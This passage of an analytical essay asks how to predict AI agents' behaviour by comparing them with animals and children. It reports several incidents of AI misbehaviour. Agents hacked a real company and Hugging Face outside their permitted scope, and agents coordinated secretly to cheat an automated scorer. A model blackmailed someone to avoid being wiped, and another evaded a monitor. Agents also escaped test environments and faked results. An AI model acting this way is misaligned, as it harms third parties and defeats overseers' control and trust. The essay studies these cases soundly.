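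Some of the behaviour looks more like persisting in a course of action than pursuing a goal. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Similarly, in the A-not-B task, a delay of a few seconds is enough to make infants reach where they reached before rather than where they just saw the object hidden. The resemblance doesn't imply a shared mechanism, but in both cases the time since the last reminder predicts behaviour better than the goal does.

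The model's mistaken belief may also have a source that we can check independently. Many of its training tasks took place in simulations, so the guess "this is a simulation" was usually right during training. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards the same guess whenever they were unsure. However, it could not find a definite cause, and such a bias would not explain why a model would think that harmful actions are acceptable in a simulation.

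No single explanation fits the other models either. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most replays.

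The general kind of behaviour was predictable. Anthropic had already seen Claude models justify price-fixing in a business simulation and search recklessly for login details. "It pursues the assigned task and finds excuses for getting past whatever is in the way" would have summarised those cases well and predicted the later behaviour fairly well. But the company's pre-release tests did not show how serious the behaviour could be. None of them had combined conflicting signs of whether the situation was real with a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution.

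In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional employee far less often when it wrote that the situation was a test. A plausible forecast from this result, that models behave better when they think nothing is real, would also have failed. In Anthropic's 2026 simulation of the hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, which makes the result less alarming. The two experiments also differ in what a test would be for, since a model has a reason to behave well if it suspects a test of its ethics and a reason to hack if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise.

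### The Hugging Face incident and the argument over words

OpenAI's agents caused a larger incident in the summer of 2026, when they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity problems. According to Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, 30 to 40 per cent of the problems were unintentionally impossible, and training had made the agents very persistent.

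Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the behaviour of AI agents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary of the findings describes about 1,200 agents coordinating through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole set of problems, and they then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept the cheats. Some agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail.

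Observers disagreed about the agents' aims before these details came out. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools says the AI followed its instructions, while the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer calls the attack almost entirely self-directed. Instructions to attack computer systems explain much of the agents' behaviour, but not why they worked on each other's problems.

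In late August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident in what he called plain English. He described successive groups of agents as "civilizations", wrote about what they felt and wanted, and called their shutdown a death. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected in a post, which Marcus (2026) reprints at length in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth wrote that agents feel and want nothing, and follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He thought Patel's language distracted people from OpenAI's poor safeguards, could mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encouraged calls for AI rights. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) preferred OpenAI's explanation that the agents were seeking reward by cheating, were extremely persistent, and communicated without permission.

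Seth is right that the logs are not evidence that the agents have feelings. An agent that writes about its gut instinct may only be imitating what people write. His comparison with water is less helpful, because we can predict where water will go from the shape of the slope, but nobody could have predicted the message board by reading the agents' code. We can say an agent wants to pass a test without implying that it feels anything. Cheung credits the mathematician Timothy Gowers with a definition like this, in which a system wants something if its outward behaviour can reasonably be seen as fulfilling an aim.

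Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defended describing AI agents in human terms because doing so predicts their behaviour better. He argued that treating agents as human-like explains why they sacrificed themselves, helped the group at no benefit to themselves, and formed a hierarchy, and why some argued or refused to cooperate. Treating them as "stochastic parrots", systems that only recombine text from their training, requires in his view a new theory for each of these behaviours.

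All four behaviours were already known when Goedecke wrote, so he was explaining them rather than predicting them. People sometimes sacrifice themselves and sometimes refuse, so "they are like people" would have fitted either result. Goedecke also repeats Dennett's point about chess programs, but a chess program is not much like a person, so the point supports attributing goals to agents rather than treating them as human-like.

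Goedecke also cites earlier predictions, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Bayesians vs. Barbarians", which asks how a society of perfectly rational people could defend itself against invaders who do not fear death. If the essay predicted self-sacrificing agents, it did so by treating them as optimisers who can agree on a plan, not as ordinary humans. Goedecke's other evidence is that sceptics were still laughing at the idea of useful AI agents in April 2025. He concedes that this is partly unfair, because someone can be wrong about how capable agents would become without being wrong about how human-like they are.

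Even people who expected trouble disagreed about whether they had foreseen this incident. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) called it "exactly what has been predicted", but also more so than he had considered possible. Cotra, who had spent weeks on the investigation, published her reaction on Planned Obsolescence under the title *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

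The agents' past behaviour was a better guide to what they would do than either account of their nature. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to cover their tracks. Anyone who had read about these incidents could have predicted that persistent agents given impossible problems would cheat and try to escape, but would have had much less reason to expect 1,200 agents to organise themselves.

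Anthropic's later simulation of the attack gives some evidence about what made the difference. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to be more willing to cheat for reward attacked in 38 per cent of runs. All nine had learned from human writing, so that model's training can explain why only it attacked, but being human-like cannot. The simulation was much simpler than the real incident and used another company's models, and its agents found notes about the attack that others had supposedly left, so it provides little evidence about how such cooperation begins.

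The agents' apparent self-sacrifice could be tested in a similar way. An agent whose own problem is impossible may give up nothing by helping the others. Researchers could give some agents solvable problems and others impossible ones, and ask people on each side of the argument to predict how many in each group would give up their own chance of success. They would also need to count what the agents did rather than rely on the agents' descriptions. In the METR investigation, AI models did much of the reading, and Wijk says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the models' analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

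## How far the lessons carry over to language models

Some of the tests that work on animals and children require researchers to know beforehand what the subject wants, while others don't. Psychologists can be fairly sure what a rat wants because they can make it hungry before the experiment. Researchers testing a language model have no prior knowledge that is as reliable.

### What we know in advance about a dog and a chatbot

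Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can often make a reasonable guess at the third. With animals, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses at the desire in most situations, so the observer can work out beliefs from actions. For example, a hungry dog that walks past a sausage in an open cupboard probably hasn't noticed it.

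Researchers disagree about whether language models have desires and, if so, which ones. An observer therefore has to guess both the belief and the desire behind a model's behaviour. If a model recommends a bad restaurant, it may believe the restaurant is good, or it may be agreeing with a user who praised it.

A model's beliefs also depend more on context than an animal's do. Suppose a user writes that the year is 1890 and asks how to get from London to New York, and the model recommends a steamship. The prompt may have changed what the model believes about the date, or the model may be playing along. As Smith and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to show that a model is lying. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and the prompt that produced the statement may also have changed the belief.

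With people, the best evidence of a lie is often an action. A man who says the ice on a pond is safe but walks around it probably doesn't believe what he said. A model in an ordinary conversation can only produce text. If it calls the ice safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, we have no more reason to treat one statement as its real belief than the other. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that use tools, because these have more chances to do something that contradicts what they say. If an agent reports a successful backup and then copies all the files again, when nobody asked for two copies, its action suggests that it doesn't believe its report.

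Knowing what an agent wants is not always enough to predict what it will do. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is probably right.

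Smith and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a language model. Researchers trained the model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to fool the monitor, or just writing harshly about some people by reflex. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think that only further tests could tell. One test would be to tell the model that the monitor had been switched off. A model that was hiding nationality from the monitor would then have a reason to start mentioning it, while a model acting on reflex should write as before.

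Models are easier to study than animals in one respect. A rat remembers a test it has taken, but researchers can give a thousand identical copies of a model a thousand versions of a test, and no copy will be affected by the others' attempts. They can also repeat part of a model's training with one change, which is impossible with a child's upbringing. But no single upbringing explains a model's behaviour, because the model has learned from the writing of millions of authors and then gone through several further kinds of training. Biologists distinguish what an animal inherits from what it learns, but Smith and colleagues see no obvious way to make that distinction in a model.

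### Learning about goals from human writing

Unlike rats, which learn about food by eating it, language models learn about goals largely from text in which people describe what they and others want, and what they do about it. This helps us predict a model's behaviour in familiar situations. If a model is working as a shop's customer assistant and a customer complains about a broken kettle, we can expect it to apologise and offer a refund or a replacement, because a human assistant would. The prediction works whether or not the model cares about the customer, because it was trained on many exchanges written by people who did, or who had to behave as if they did.

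The same training makes a model's statements about its own goals weak evidence of those goals, because a model without a goal may claim it nearly as often as a model that has it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that toddlers ask for a biscuit 60 per cent of the time when they want one and 2 per cent of the time when they don't. If we start with even odds that a toddler wants a biscuit, a request raises them to 30 to 1. Now suppose that models that would resist being switched off write "I don't want to be shut down" in 60 per cent of conversations on the subject, and that models that would not resist write it in 50 per cent, because robots in fiction so often say it. If we start with even odds that a model would resist, reading that sentence raises them only to 1.2 to 1.

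Models have also been trained on text about psychologists' tests. In one, a variation on the story of Sally's marble, a child sees that a Smarties box contains a pencil and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, says it is much less clear what this test measures in a model than in a child. A model may have memorised the test, or may respond to the wording of the question. Psychologists can study thought separately from language in people who have lost much of their language to a stroke but can still solve logic puzzles or compose music, but they can't separate the two in a model that receives every test as text.

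### Three candidates for the objective

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to cut refund payments by a tenth, and an automatic check reads the total from a monthly report. During training, the agent earned rewards for passing checks like this one. An agent that pursued its training objective might change the figure in the report. An agent that pursued its assigned task would pay customers less than the shop owes them. An agent that acted on the values of its persona, an honest and helpful assistant, would tell the owner that customers are entitled to the money. Saying the agent "pursues its objective" therefore doesn't predict what it will do unless we specify which of these three we mean.

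The training objective is usually the least useful of the three for predicting what a model will do next. Smith and colleagues liken saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals do not think about. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, makes the practical objection that to predict an answer from the goal of guessing the next word, an observer would need to know in detail which words the model expects to follow which others, and the goal then adds nothing to the prediction. The training objective is more useful for predicting which errors a model will make, as it was with GPT-4's ciphers.

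*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model in a scenario where its assigned task and its persona's values seem to conflict. Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee, Kyle, in this scenario. The model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read emails revealing that Kyle was about to wipe it, with his superiors' approval, and that he was having an affair. Models that blackmailed Kyle often reasoned that they could no longer serve American interests once wiped. After further training in ethics, a model in the same position wrote that it was meant to serve those interests through legitimate means, and accepted the wipe.

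Both models accepted the assigned goal but interpreted it differently. An observer who knew only that a model was trying to serve American interests could therefore have predicted either outcome. To judge which was more likely, the observer would also have needed to know what the model would treat as permitted under that goal, which depends on the persona.

Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that the model treated the prompt, in which an AI facing shutdown discovers a secret affair, as the start of a dramatic story, and behaved as it had learned from pretraining that AIs in such stories behave. In a related test, which involved sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name affected neither the assigned task nor the ways of completing it, so a model that simply pursued the task should have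 behaved the same under any name. The result would make sense if safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, although the model still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

### Simulators and characters

The idea that a language model plays characters is older than today's assistants. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model infers what kind of person wrote a text and continues it as that person would. This follows from next-word prediction. If a text begins by claiming that plants have feelings, the model can predict the rest better by inferring what else its writer is likely to believe.

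Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling them by author. About a third of the articles it then produced fitted the first kind of author, a third fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal activity partway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for the first kind of author, 89 per cent of its output matched that author's beliefs.

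The network's articles contradicted one another, so the network as a whole believed neither set of statements. An observer could still predict the rest of an article from its opening by attributing beliefs to an imaginary author.

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots in similar terms, as systems that play a role. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to think of an object, then tries to identify it by asking questions. If the user gives up and has the model generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. The model has only kept its answers consistent with there being an object, whereas a person would have had one in mind from the start.

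These accounts describe the models of their time well. Developers have since put much more effort into training a single character, and a reasoning model can write down an object before the game begins. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) updates the idea accordingly, proposing that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users are talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. The paper recommends reasoning about this character much as we would about a person.

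That advice is useful if the observer describes the character precisely before seeing what the model does. For example, "an assistant who resents being interrupted" implies that the model will behave worse after interruptions and normally otherwise.

### Whether models have beliefs and desires

Interpretationists, such as Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) considered whether models merely pass on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. They think this view can explain how even new sentences get their meaning, but has trouble when a model invents a name for something new and goes on to use it. An interpretationist can say that the model intended to refer to that thing. *What does ChatGPT want?* (Goldstein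 and Lederman, 2025) applies interpretationism to desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find that coding agents provide the best evidence of desires in language models. These agents break a large job into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But the user sets their goals, they usually remember nothing from one session to the next, and several kinds of training and instruction influence their behaviour in conflicting ways.

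Language models get their goals from users, but this hardly makes them harder to predict. Employees get goals from their bosses, and we can still predict that an employee who has to finish a report by Friday will work late on Thursday. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a greater threat to prediction, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. They offer two possible replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess has the goal of winning and no goals related to the poem the model wrote yesterday. The other is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads it to say different things to different people.

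Treating each conversation as a separate agent works well for predicting the next move in a game. It doesn't help an observer who has watched a model in a hundred conversations predict what it will do in the next, which a company needs to know before it lets the model handle its accounts. The objective of pleasing the user applies across conversations, but it can explain almost any answer unless we specify what pleases whom. It also explains refusals poorly, since they seldom please the person who asked. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

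Frankish concluded that models have a great many beliefs but only one desire. When he asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, it said that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that the bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. An observer could have predicted the gist of all these answers by attributing to ChatGPT the single belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

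Frankish saw no reason to think that ChatGPT wanted to inform him. People want to inform each other because they have needs they can't meet alone, and a language model has no needs. He concluded that its only desire is to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text and has to reply as a cooperative speaker would.

The argument from needs seems too strong. A chess program has no needs either, but we predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, and assuming only that it wants to play chess would predict them much less well. The chat game also explains little about agents that edit files and spend money. Frankish attributes more desires to people because what they say fits into a large pattern of other behaviour. Models did little besides chat when he wrote, but they now do much more, so by his own reasoning we may need to attribute more desires to them.

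Others reject this vocabulary altogether. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. An interpretationist would reply that a model has intentions if attributing them explains what it does. This dispute matters less for prediction than one might expect. Even if a model's statement "I have deleted the file" is literally meaningless, a user who reads it has good reason to look for the file in the bin. Van Dijk makes the related point that we can't observe people's mental states either, and that we attribute them because that is a simple way to predict what people will do.

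### How stable a persona's values are

The persona's values are useful for prediction only if they hold in situations that training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing nothing wrong in scenarios closely resembling the test reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

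They then trained the model on examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, with no chance to blackmail anyone. This reduced misbehaviour to about 1 per cent using 3 million tokens of text, whereas training on test-like scenarios had needed about 85 million to achieve the same. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader check for bad behaviour. The content of the advice mattered as well as the practice of giving it. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

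The difference is like that between a rat that has learned which way to turn and one that has learned where the food is. Training on test-like scenarios mostly taught the model what to do in those scenarios. Training on the advice changed how it behaved in a different kind of scenario, as we would expect if it had learned to follow these ethical principles rather than just to avoid blackmail in the test.

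The models still did not consistently express these values as their own. After training on documents about the constitution, they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has used these methods on all its production models since then, which should include Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models that attacked a real company during a cybersecurity exercise. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that Claude might still take harmful actions in situations their tests do not cover.

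In these experiments, training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate, broader checks. Some other training datasets had little effect even on the test. The most successful training showed that values can carry over from advice to action, but it was the best of many attempts and was tested only on older models and a few kinds of scenario. An observer shouldn't assume that a new model's values will carry over as well until the model has been tested in unfamiliar situations.

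Other researchers have looked for the persona inside the model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The News International's *AI with human traits may be safer, Anthropic study finds* reports that there were 171 of them, including joy and anxiety, and that they affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that training pushes models to act like a human-like character, and that they may therefore develop machinery that imitates parts of human psychology. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control character traits, but says that shaping a model's character is "more of an art than a science".

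Such patterns are useful because researchers can measure them separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. If a pattern linked to anxiety appears before a model cuts corners, researchers can check whether it also appears before the model does so again. But finding the patterns doesn't show that the persona's values are stable. A state like anxiety comes and goes within a conversation, so behaviour that depends on it may be less stable than a list of the model's values suggests.

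### Studying models as ethologists study animals

In an October 2026 opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, Professor Miller, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed studying AI as if it were a new species. He compared language models to dogs. People bred dogs to respond to human gestures and to be easy to read, so dogs seem to think more like us than they do. Developers have similarly trained models to be easy to talk to. Miller would rather begin as ethologists do, by observing behaviour and remembering that very different minds can behave similarly.

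The ethologist Niko Tinbergen thought that explaining a behaviour meant answering four questions, about its mechanism, its development, its purpose and how it compares across species. Researchers could ask the same questions about a chatbot that apologises. They could look for internal activity that comes before an apology and see whether suppressing it prevents the apology. They could test saved copies from different stages of training to find out when the chatbot began to apologise. They could check whether the people who rated its answers preferred apologetic ones. They could also see whether other companies' models apologise in the same situations.

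Comparing models is harder than comparing species. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, which is good evidence that wings are useful for flying. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, and some have learned from each other's answers, so a habit they share may come from a common source. Comparisons between models and animals are also uncertain. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from the Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in biological brains.

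Miller's advice can be combined with the seemingly conflicting advice of Marks and colleagues, who recommend thinking about the Assistant much as we would about a person. Dog owners, for example, often think their dog looks guilty because it knows it has misbehaved. In 2009, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested this by sometimes misleading owners about whether their dog had eaten a forbidden treat. The dogs looked guilty mainly when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. The human comparison supplied a hypothesis, and an experiment of the kind ethologists do showed what was wrong with it. Researchers could test a chatbot's apologies in the same way, by complaining about mistakes it did not make.

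### Which tests carry over

The tests that transfer most directly don't require knowing the model's objective. Researchers can compare how well a goal, a fixed rule and random guessing predict a model's behaviour in new situations, as they can for a mouse. They can also block the usual route to a result, for example by removing the program a coding agent normally uses to convert files, and see whether the agent finds another way. Pfungst's method with Clever Hans also works, and is easier to use with a model than with a horse because the prompt contains every cue from the questioner. To find out whether a model is solving a problem or agreeing with the user, researchers can have the user suggest a wrong answer.

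Other tests need changes. Outcome devaluation requires a training stage and a check that the model has registered the outcome's loss of value. Consistency tests need several wordings of each question and, ideally, choices with consequences, such as a real budget for an agent to spend. Tests of delay, like the A-not-B task, should measure the delay in turns or amount of text since the last reminder, because the seconds a model spends waiting for a reply have little effect on it.

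The Smarties test and others like it need new stories that the model can't have read, and would be better still if they had the model act instead of asking it what someone thinks. Suppose an agent has to leave a document where a colleague will find it. The team's shared folder has moved, but the colleague has been away and doesn't know. An agent that takes the colleague's belief into account should leave the document, or at least a note, in the folder's old location.

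Some methods don't transfer at all. Infants look longer at events they did not expect, and the nearest equivalent in a language model is how low a probability it assigns to the next word. But that probability reflects what is likely to come next in the text, not what the character the model is portraying expects. In a story about a surprise party, a model can assign a probability near 1 to the guest being astonished, even though the guest did not expect the party.

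Researchers can make food more valuable to a rat by withholding it, whatever else the rat is doing, and the rat's behaviour then shows what it knows about getting food. A language model has no known need that researchers could increase in this way. Telling a model that it is starving would only lead it to play a starving character.
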